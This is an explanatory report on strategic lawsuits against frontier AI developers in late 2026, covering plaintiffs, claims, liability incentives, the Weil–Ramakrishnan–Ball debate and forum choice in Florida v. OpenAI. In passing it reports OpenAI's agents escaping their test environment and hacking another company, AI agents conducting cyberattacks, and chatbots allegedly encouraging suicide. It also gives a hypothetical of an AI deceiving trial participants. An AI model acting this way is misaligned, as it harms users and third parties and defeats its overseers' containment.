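# Strategic litigation in several jurisdictions and the conduct of frontier AI developers

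## What is strategic litigation, and who is suing the frontier AI developers?

Strategic litigation means suing to change conduct, law or policy beyond the dispute between the parties. American lawyers often trace the modern practice to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the civil-rights group whose cases against segregated schools led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Campaigners and governments later used it against tobacco companies and oil producers. The newest targets are the frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. These companies offer much the same models in most of the world, but a court's orders bind only the people and firms under its power. It is far from clear that winning in one place, or even in several, would change what a developer does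 everywhere.

In strategic litigation, the plaintiff or a backer wants more than compensation for a past loss. They may also want a ruling that later courts will follow, a company's internal documents, or a change to its product. Courts don't classify cases this way, and one case is often both an ordinary claim for compensation and a strategic suit. For example, a family whose child has died may want compensation and an apology, while the nonprofit that helped them sue wants a precedent. The Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit, describes its part in suits against OpenAI, Google and the companion-chatbot service Character.AI in *Policy in Action*. It calls the suits strategic litigation and hopes they will set precedents for how American law treats AI in general. The two aims can conflict when the defendant offers to settle, because the family may have good reason to accept but a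 settlement sets no precedent.

A lawsuit's effect can also differ from its purpose. A publisher that only wants licence fees might win a ruling that changes how every developer gathers training data, while a campaign group might lose on a technicality and change nothing. An account of strategic litigation should therefore include commercial copyright suits as well as campaigners' cases.

### Who sues

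Injured people and their families sue over what a chatbot told a user. In June 2026, The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* counted more than 20 such suits against OpenAI. The claims ranged from wrongful death by suicide to emotional dependency and delusional thinking. Some plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. Families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia and at Florida State University are suing over the attackers' earlier conversations with it. By October, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer.

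Rights holders, meaning authors, news publishers, record labels and other owners of creative work, have filed far more suits. *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026), from the case-tracking website Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted 85 copyright suits in the United States and 27 elsewhere in February 2026. The same site's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) put the US total at 139 by the end of August, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, reported eight more AI copyright suits in November alone. The site's totals include suits against music generators, search start-ups and other AI companies, so fewer target frontier developers, though a single suit can name most of them. The publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books sued eight companies at once, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and X.AI, according to Bloomberg Law's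 *'Chicken Soup' Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026). Elsevier and other book publishers sued Mark Zuckerberg as well as Meta, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026).

Nonprofits can sue in their own names. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued five frontier developers to stop further development of advanced models. Public Citizen, which announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), describes litigation on its website as a way to deter wrongdoing and affect policy. Unlike a bereaved family, such groups have difficulty showing that a chatbot injured them, and California lets private plaintiffs use its unfair-competition statute only if they have lost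 money or property. The four groups argue that the developers' conduct forced them to divert resources from other planned work, as ABC News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can sue on the public's behalf without showing a loss of their own. Florida's attorney general was the first to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona's are Republicans, although the Republican administration in Washington has so far declined to regulate AI on any large scale. The group is still small compared with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

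Developers can be sued for agreeing to slow down as well as for showing too little caution. In September 2026, four paying subscribers brought a federal antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI progress (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*).

### What they claim and what a court can give

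Injured people mostly sue for product liability or negligence. In a product-liability claim, the plaintiff argues that a product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, often without having to prove that anyone was careless. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both claims normally require an injury that has already happened.

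Public nuisance is a broader claim that conduct unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety, and a plaintiff can use it against a danger that is still unfolding. A consumer-protection claim, often brought by a state, alleges that a business deceived customers or traded unfairly. In these cases, a developer's public statements about safety matter as much as what its model did. Copyright claims allege copying without permission, and American developers usually answer with "fair use", a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Data-protection claims allege that a developer collected or used personal information without proper notice or consent.

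If a plaintiff wins, the court can award damages, which compensate for a loss. A state may also collect civil penalties. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a temporary injunction applies while the case is pending. During discovery, which comes well before a final judgment, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, so a plaintiff who goes on to lose may still obtain the company's internal records.

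Many suits end in a settlement instead. A private settlement binds only those who sign it, and they can keep its terms secret. In a class action, where a few plaintiffs represent many, a judge must approve the settlement. Settlements can also include promises about a product. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

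### The main lines of litigation in December 2026

The table lists the main suits against frontier developers. The entries for the states' cases come from Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Those for the nonprofits' cases come from Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and those for the copyright cases come from Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) and the summary of rulings in Contreras (2026, University of Utah). "Forum" means the court that hears a case, and therefore the country or state it is in.

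| Plaintiffs and defendants | Forum | Main claims | Remedy sought | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured users and families v. OpenAI | A California court for 12 joined cases; other courts | Product liability, negligence, failure to warn | Damages; in some cases, safer design | Dozens of suits pending | The Next Web |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Florida | Consumer protection, product liability, public nuisance | Penalties; a bar on new models without outside oversight | Motion for the bar pending since September | Claims Journal |
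| Eight other states v. OpenAI | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages; in some suits, limits on self-improving models | Began 14 October 2026 | Xinhua |
| Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair competition, including practices that create a public nuisance | An injunction and no money | Began 12 November 2026 | Irreplaceable Education Fund |
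| Authors and news publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Federal court in Manhattan | Copyright | Damages and injunctions | Judge to decide on fair use without a trial | Hendrix |
| Authors v. Anthropic | Federal court in Northern California | Copyright, including pirated books | Damages | Class settled for $1.5 billion; some who opted out have sued separately | Bloomberg Law |
| Authors v. Meta | Federal court in Northern California | Copyright | Damages | Meta won on fair use; other issues await trial | Contreras |

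The rights holders are in federal court because copyright is federal law. The states and the nonprofits chose state courts, and only they are asking for orders about future models. As of mid-November, no judge had ruled on such a request.

Most of the litigation is also in the United States, which had about three-quarters of the world's AI copyright suits in the February count. In South Korea, the broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS have sued OpenAI. The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, and Canadian publishers have sued Anthropic, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). So far, the jurisdictions putting pressure on developers have mostly been American states.

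### AI in federal court opinions

A list of prominent suits is a poor guide to what judges actually deal with. *Visible to the Court*, by Yu and Hutson (2026) with two colleagues at the University of Washington, studies this systematically. The researchers searched the US government's public repository of federal court opinions, the written decisions in which judges explain their rulings, for those that used "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages. The last search, on 25 April 2026, returned 727 opinions. One of the researchers read them and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559 from 2006 onwards.

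The team developed its categories by hand on small batches of cases, then used GPT-5 to sort the rest. Two people checked a random sample of 50 cases. Agreement on the topic of a case was high, at 0.86 where 1 is perfect, but 50 cases is a small sample for checking the smaller categories.

| Area | Opinions | Typical dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | A party used AI to write court filings |
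| Intellectual property | 135 | Patents, trade secrets, trademarks, copyright |
| Consumer protection | 86 | Misleading statements about AI to customers or investors |
| Data protection | 43 | Scans of people's faces without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | Negligence and other injuries |
| Justice and equity | 22 | Discrimination, for example in hiring |
| Anti-competition | 18 | Monopoly and unfair restraint of trade |

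The largest group of opinions is about litigants and lawyers using AI, not how it is built. Excluding that group leaves 342 opinions, of which about two-fifths concern intellectual property and a quarter consumer protection. Even these figures overstate how much courts supervise AI developers. In 57 of the 135 intellectual-property opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another. Only 29 came from people or firms suing because a developer had used their work. Generative AI, which produces text or images, was at issue in just 44 of the 342 opinions.

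The study also counts opinions rather than lawsuits. One case can produce several opinions, and a case that settles early may produce none. The study omits state and foreign courts, which is a serious gap for understanding litigation against frontier developers because the eight attorneys general and the nonprofits chose those courts. Its search also ended before Florida sued, so it is best read as a description of the federal courts just before the most ambitious cases.

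Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures and harms. About 26% of the incidents concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. They attribute this partly to the fact that courts usually want a concrete injury to an identifiable plaintiff, not a risk or a near miss. Anyone who sues over what a future model might do therefore has to present that danger as a wrong the developer is already committing. This helps explain why the nonprofits rely on unfair competition and public nuisance, and why their complaint opens with cyberattacks that AI agents have already carried out.

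### When a suit has shifted conduct

A lawsuit has shifted a developer's conduct only if a change followed the suit, the change was more than a payment, and whoever credits the suit has considered other possible causes.

Timing is the easiest condition to check. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections, in August 2026. The eight states sued in October, so their suits cannot have caused it, although Florida's suit and the earlier private ones might have. Requiring the suit to come before the change is a little too strict, since a company may change a product because it expects a suit, and this condition excludes that deterrence.

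This report does not count payments as a shift in conduct, because a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement counts only to the extent that the company now obtains or uses books differently.

A lawsuit's effect on a company is hard to isolate because a new statute, bad publicity, a rival's product or an accident inside the company can each produce the change that a plaintiff would like to take credit for. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Afterwards the company said that it had paused training its most capable models, as Claims Journal reported. But in July OpenAI's own agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked another company, which would have been reason enough to pause without a lawsuit.

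## How can a lawsuit change what a company does?

A company facing a lawsuit may change its product because a judge orders it to, because it promised to in a settlement, or because it doesn't want to pay for the same harm twice. Lawsuits can also expose internal documents, worry investors and insurers, and give legislators a reason to act. Each of these routes tends to fail at a particular step.

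### Damages as a price on risk

Economists treat damages as a price on causing harm. On the standard account, a firm takes any precaution that costs less than the expected liability it removes. Expected liability is the chance of a harm multiplied by what the firm would have to pay if the harm occurred.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a 2% chance of causing harm for which its developer would owe $500 million, and that extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce the developer's expected liability by $5 million (1% of $500 million), so a developer that cares only about money would pay up to $5 million for it. The developer has this incentive even if nobody has won or filed a case, as long as it expects that victims would sue and collect.

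Victims would often be unable to prove that the chatbot was to blame for all of the harm. If they could prove it for only a quarter of the harm, the same testing would reduce expected liability by $1.25 million, and the developer would no longer spend $2 million on it.

Causation is hard to prove in AI cases. In an example from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login details, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes a worse problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run it privately and the developer has no log of its use. This is the riskier way to release a model, and it also makes suing harder,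 because victims of a cyberattack have more trouble showing which model the attacker used.

Judges can make it easier to prove that carelessness caused harm. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that when a careless act raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, this is enough to support a finding that the carelessness caused it. Such a rule helps a family that knows which chatbot their child was using, but not a victim who doesn't know there is a developer to sue.

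### Harm larger than the company

A firm cannot lose more than it has, so once a possible harm exceeds its assets, a larger harm costs it nothing extra. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage, and which can choose between three safety programmes. The first three columns below are Ramakrishnan's figures, and the other two follow by multiplication.

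| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Including its expected loss, the basic programme costs this developer $60 million and the comprehensive one costs $205 million. It will choose the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one would reduce total expected harm by $1.8 billion.

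Ramakrishnan argues, correctly, that a negligence rule does better here, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing and so can gain from extra precautions. On these figures, though, the gain is small. Replacing the basic programme with a stronger one can save the developer at most its $50 million expected loss. A negligence rule might lead it to adopt the advanced programme, if its lawyers thought a jury would probably accept that as reasonable care, but not the comprehensive programme, which costs $190 million more than the basic one.

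Whether AI developers could pay damages depends on the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which of them a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid, but smaller start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the cash but might have raised it if their investors had stayed confident. The leading developers can therefore afford the chatbot and copyright claims they have faced so far, and the threat of damages should influence them in the ordinary way. That threat does much less to deter the catastrophes that some campaigners most want to prevent.

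A developer that already expects a ruinous judgment may even take more risks, which Ramakrishnan calls a "gamble for resurrection". Years can pass between a disaster and a final judgment, and in that time the company might race to build something profitable enough to pay the damages. The company has little left to lose if this causes a second disaster.

### Orders, documents and outside pressure

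An injunction avoids the problem of a company's limited assets, because the company must obey or face penalties for contempt of court, whatever the precaution costs. Injunctions are hard to get, however. A plaintiff usually has to persuade the judge that money would not be an adequate remedy, and the order must describe the required conduct precisely enough for someone to check compliance. An order to add parental controls meets that requirement more easily than an order to make the model safe.

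A lawsuit can hurt a company before any judgment by exposing its internal documents. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove carelessness, so the plaintiff's lawyers have a reason to investigate. The exposure of the tobacco companies' internal records is the famous example. Ramakrishnan also cites evidence that private lawyers' investigations have helped to start car recalls, and older studies of corporate wrongdoing in which damage to reputation deterred firms more than the financial penalty did. Plaintiffs are already investigating AI companies. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. OpenAI says that its testing was thorough.

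But documents come out in discovery only if the case survives early motions to dismiss and doesn't settle first. More seriously, a company expecting discovery may avoid creating the documents, which is Ramakrishnan's main warning about liability. A developer that investigates a risk produces evidence that its model can cause harm and that it knew this. That evidence can expose it to punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Makers of drugs or cars have the same incentive not to look, but regulators force them to test. Frontier developers face far weaker requirements, and the public relies on them to discover dangers that few outsiders are equipped to find.

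No one seems to have measured how strongly the fear of lawsuits discourages AI companies from looking for dangers or recording them. The closest evidence comes from insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of an attack. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that these lawyers sometimes keep information about which safeguards were in place out of the record, because they fear its use in a later lawsuit. But testing also helps a defendant. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's lawsuit relies on the safety results it published for the model. Liability probably encourages testing that a company expects to pass and discourages the open-ended testing that would find new dangers.

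Investors and insurers can add to the pressure of a lawsuit. A big claim may lower a company's share price or make it harder to raise money, though the evidence on share prices comes mostly from climate cases. An insurer could in principle charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst, but at present insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic is paying its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. An insurer that covers so little of a developer's risk has little influence over how it trains a model.

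Even insurers willing to demand safeguards may not know which ones to require. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, a standard safeguard. But Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers relied on questionnaires, set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry, and often had no good evidence about which safeguards worked. Trout thinks insurers could still reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but only if the law required developers to buy cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that they jointly own. No such insurer exists by default, so this route also needs legislation.

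Most claims end in settlements. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that very few tort cases (claims for wrongful injury, including negligence and product liability) reach trial. A settlement can include promises about a product, as Meta's settlement with the states did, and it can do so years before a court would have ruled. A family may accept money without any such promise, but an attorney general has more reason to insist on one because they answer to voters.

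A case may also prompt a new law, which then binds companies that nobody has sued. American legislatures have begun to pass statutes aimed at the harms in the chatbot suits, including suicides. But litigation can also lead to laws that protect defendants. By the 1980s, as Ball recounts, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment were struggling to get insurance because of the lawsuits against them. Many states responded by capping some kinds of damages, and Congress moved vaccine injuries into a separate compensation scheme. California has recently shown a milder form of the same caution with AI. Its governor vetoed a 2024 bill that relied on liability, and the 2025 law he signed concentrates on reporting. The law's fines are too small to matter much to a large developer, since, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, they are capped at $1 million even when an incident causes over 50 deaths or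 more than $1 billion in damage.

### What suing in many places adds

Campaigners who expect to lose most of their cases may still have a good reason to bring many of them. Suppose that each of *n* courts would grant a certain order with probability *p*, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one grants it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 10, the chance that at least one court grants the order is about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real odds. The result also depends heavily on the courts deciding independently. If all ten follow the same reasoning, they all grant the order or all refuse it, and the chance stays near 5%. If there is an even chance that they all follow the same reasoning, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance of at least one order is about 23%.

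Real courts fall between these extremes. The nine states suing OpenAI bring overlapping claims about the same product, and judges in one state will read what judges in another have written. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that American states have taken quite different approaches to whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and they may split in the same way over the misuse of AI.

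Ten suits produce half an order on average, whether the courts all rule the same way or rule independently. If they all rule the same way, there is a 5% chance of ten orders. If they rule independently, there is a 40% chance of at least one order, and about four times in five it is exactly one. Suing in many independent courts therefore helps only if a single order is enough, which means that the strictest order has to bind beyond its own territory or the developer has to decide that complying everywhere is easier than splitting its product. If each order applies only within its own territory, independent courts make at least one order more likely but don't increase the campaigners' expected gain.

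Damages, by contrast, add up across jurisdictions. In the testing example above, the developer skipped the $2 million test because victims could prove only a quarter of the harm. If victims could prove another quarter in a second jurisdiction, the test would remove $2.5 million of expected liability, which is more than it costs. But the developer must have assets that can be seized to pay the damages. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, warns that a judgment may be hard to enforce in a country where the developer owns little, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's awards.

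Developers face a greater risk of losing at least once when they are sued in more courts. A company that faces ten independent courts, each with a 95% chance of ruling in its favour, has only a 60% chance of winning everywhere. Ball worries that "one case, one court, one bad ruling" could disrupt the American AI industry for months.

### The dispute over liability for frontier AI

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants liability to be the main way of governing AI. His paper *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) has the most direct answer to the problem of harm that no company could pay for. Weil would make developers pay punitive damages for near-misses, so that they pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, while they still have money. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.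 Ordinary compensation is $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

Weil admits that current law makes such an award difficult. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. They also dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation, and this one is 200 times as large. The award also depends entirely on a probability that no one knows how to estimate. If the jury had said 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, and at 2% they would have been $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risk earlier and with less information. That is only partly convincing, because a regulator can order a safety test after deciding that a risk is serious,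 whereas a jury must estimate the risk's probability to set these damages.

The proposal also makes the disclosure problem worse. Under Weil's rule, a developer whose accident caused $10 million in harm could owe $2 billion if the plaintiffs show that it was nearly a catastrophe. Much of the evidence for that would come from the developer's own inquiry into what went wrong, which gives it a strong reason not to hold one. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts the related objection that developers might work to eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones, and suggests increasing punitive damages most where preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This might give developers better incentives about which risks to reduce, but it would not address companies that hide accidents.

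Strict liability would make a company's internal records less useful to a plaintiff, who would no longer need to prove fault. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues listed it as an option in 2024, but Ramakrishnan now considers it a partial solution at best. Juries would still award more against a company that knew of the danger, and the company would still have a reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures add extra damages when a developer fails to discover and disclose an injury, or fails to hire independent investigators. Combined with Weil's near-miss damages, that could make hiding an accident more expensive than admitting it, at least when someone eventually finds out.

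The two also disagree about which harms negligence law can cover. Weil argues that a negligence claim fails when no known precaution would have prevented what the model did, because the court can't name a step the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger, since few companies would want to tell a jury that they had released something they could not control.

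Even so, Ramakrishnan defends tort law only with qualifications. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the best basis for lawsuits because it lets a court weigh a model's benefits to the public against its dangers. But liability on its own is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", Ramakrishnan argues, and independent experts or officials need the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In a 2024 newspaper article Ramakrishnan had argued that such regulation might be premature, but now says that highly dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge. Others still want to strengthen liability. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

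Dean Ball, a policy researcher, would take most claims over users' misuse of models out of the courts. He compares AI to electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster used a phone, and he thinks a developer should not be liable for everything people do with general-purpose intelligence. He also objects that lawsuits would leave the first safety standards to judges and juries with no expertise, who would set them in whatever order the cases arrived. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and passed its audits would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

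The comparison with the telephone is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't listen to calls and refuse the criminal ones, while Ball's own list of tasks for frontier developers includes monitoring use for illicit requests. The audits are a stronger idea, and they come close to what Ramakrishnan wants, because a developer can be more open with an auditor when a bad result is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. But a developer with immunity has less reason to do more than the standard requires, which van der Merwe and colleagues see as a serious drawback while safety methods are so immature. Immunity also doesn't address harm too large for a developer to pay for. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to incidents below, say, $500 million, but that would leave the courts to deal with the largest harms, which the threat of damages does least to deter.

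Ball's immunity would also not affect much of the current litigation. It covers only tort claims about misuse, and it is hard to describe a chatbot encouraging a user's suicide as misuse. Consumer-protection law, on which the state attorneys general mainly rely, would still apply to certified developers.

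## How do plaintiffs choose a court, and how far does the law let them?

A plaintiff who can sue a developer in several places will usually file where they seem most likely to win. Lawyers call this forum shopping, and they do it in ordinary commercial disputes as well as in strategic litigation.

Plaintiffs often look first at the law a court will apply. New York, for example, is a poor place to allege that an online product is addictive. In *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025), a federal judge there dismissed claims over online gambling, holding that New York's product-liability law requires a physical injury. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises defendants, compares that ruling with one from Florida, where another federal judge let design-defect claims against Character.AI go ahead. Someone who became delusional after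 months with a chatbot but suffered no bodily injury would therefore have reason to sue outside New York.

Procedure matters nearly as much to the choice of court. American courts attract plaintiffs from abroad because juries decide most damages claims, discovery is broad, lawyers will work for a share of the winnings, and the loser doesn't usually pay the winner's legal costs. In England and most of continental Europe the loser pays much of those costs, which strongly discourages a family from suing a company the size of Google. Class procedures combine thousands of small claims, which together can cover the cost of one case.

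A campaigner who wants a change in conduct may choose a different court from a family that wants damages. American judges, not juries, decide whether to grant an injunction, so the campaigner needs a judge willing to give orders to a large company. Mississippi, for example, took its tobacco claims to a court that sat without a jury. A fast court also matters more to the campaigner, because an order against releasing a model achieves little after the release.

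### Where American law lets a plaintiff sue

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a court can hear any kind of claim against a company only where the company is "at home", normally the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists five OpenAI entities, all Delaware firms with their main offices in San Francisco, so plaintiffs from anywhere can sue them in California or Delaware. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. A Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in treatment also sued in California state court (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over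 ChatGPT Health Advice*).

In any other state, the claim has to arise from the company's business there or at least relate to it. *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021) made that fairly easy to show. Ford had first sold the cars in other states, but it marketed the same models where the accidents happened, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough. Claims about a chatbot with users in every state should meet the same test. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state and earns OpenAI millions of dollars a year there.

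But a plaintiff who sues outside the company's home states can't be joined by people whose injuries have no connection to the state where the suit is filed. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb* (2017), 86 Californians and 592 people from other states sued together in California over a blood thinner. The Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear the 592 nonresidents' claims, because the drug maker was not at home in California and their injuries had nothing to do with the state. Families from twenty states could therefore sue OpenAI together in San Francisco, where it is based, but only those with a Florida injury could sue it in Florida.

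In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court gave plaintiffs another route. It upheld, by five votes to four, a Pennsylvania law that requires companies that register to do business in the state to accept being sued there over any claim. But few states have such a law, and Justice Alito, who supplied the fifth vote, suggested that it might be unconstitutional on a different ground.

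Even in California, a judge who has jurisdiction can dismiss a case because a court abroad is a much more suitable place for it. Foreign plaintiffs are at greater risk of this, because the Supreme Court said in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less respect than a local's. The Tumbler Ridge families, whose witnesses are mostly in British Columbia, could face this argument.

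### State court or federal court

Every state has its own courts and at least one federal court, and defendants tend to prefer the federal one. A defendant can remove a case, or transfer it from state to federal court, if the federal court could have heard it originally. Usually this requires either that the claim arises under federal law, or that the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A federal judge who finds that neither ground applies must remand the case, or send it back to state court.

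Plaintiffs who want to stay in state court can plead only state law and sue in the defendant's home state, where the defendant can't use the "different states" ground to move the case to federal court. California's state courts are attractive to families suing OpenAI because the company must answer any claim there and will have trouble moving the case. A state government doesn't count as a citizen of any state, so a developer sued by a state attorney general usually has to find some federal law in the case to move it.

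Plaintiffs can also undo a correct removal. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff who deletes the federal claims after removal is entitled to return to state court.

A failed attempt at removal costs the defendant little. It may have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, but only if it had no reasonable basis for trying. When OpenAI removed a Georgia radio host's defamation suit, a federal judge sent the case back to state court without ordering the company to pay the host's fees (Law360, *OpenAI Ducks Fees As Ga. Defamation Suit Is Remanded*). An appeals court later told the judge to reconsider the fees (*11th Circ. Sends OpenAI Fee Fight Back To District Court*). The host lost the suit in 2025 in state court, where he had wanted it heard.

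### The path of Florida v. OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, a rural county of about 100,000 people in the middle of the state. The venue rules required only that the claims had arisen there, and Florida alleged that the county had thousands of ChatGPT users. The choice of county also meant that if OpenAI removed the case to federal court, it would go to Fort Pierce, where Aileen Cannon is the resident judge. Florida has not said whether this influenced its choice.

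The state brought ten counts, named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and demanded a jury. It relied only on Florida law and disclaimed any federal claim. One count nevertheless depended on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires websites to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. Florida argued that breaking the federal rule was an unfair practice under the state's own consumer-protection statute, rather than suing under COPPA itself.

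OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July. It argued that the COPPA count really arose under federal law, and that the federal court could therefore hear the other nine counts too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as ...* (2026), the company also argued that a federal judge should decide how COPPA applies to AI services because the question was unsettled. Florida moved to remand the case eight days later. It called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and said the removal was an attempt at delay (*Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), from the legal-news service Mealey's).

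In September Cannon sent the case back to state court, on two grounds reported by Mealey's in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). First, a state consumer-protection claim doesn't become federal just because the alleged conduct also broke a federal law. The Supreme Court said something similar in *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), where parents suing a drug maker under state law relied on its breach of federal labelling rules. Second, "complete preemption" did not apply. Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. It is normally only a defence, which a state judge can consider. In a few fields, though, federal law displaces state law so thoroughly that courts treat every claim as federal from the start. Cannon found that children's online privacy was not one of those fields. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that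 COPPA overrides Florida's claim.

Florida had learned the value of this kind of pleading from its suit against Meta, which it brought in federal court under COPPA as well as state law (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). The case joined many similar ones in California. When Florida asked for a trial in Florida, the judge held that COPPA suits generally belong where the defendant is (Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*). A state court can't transfer a case to California in this way.

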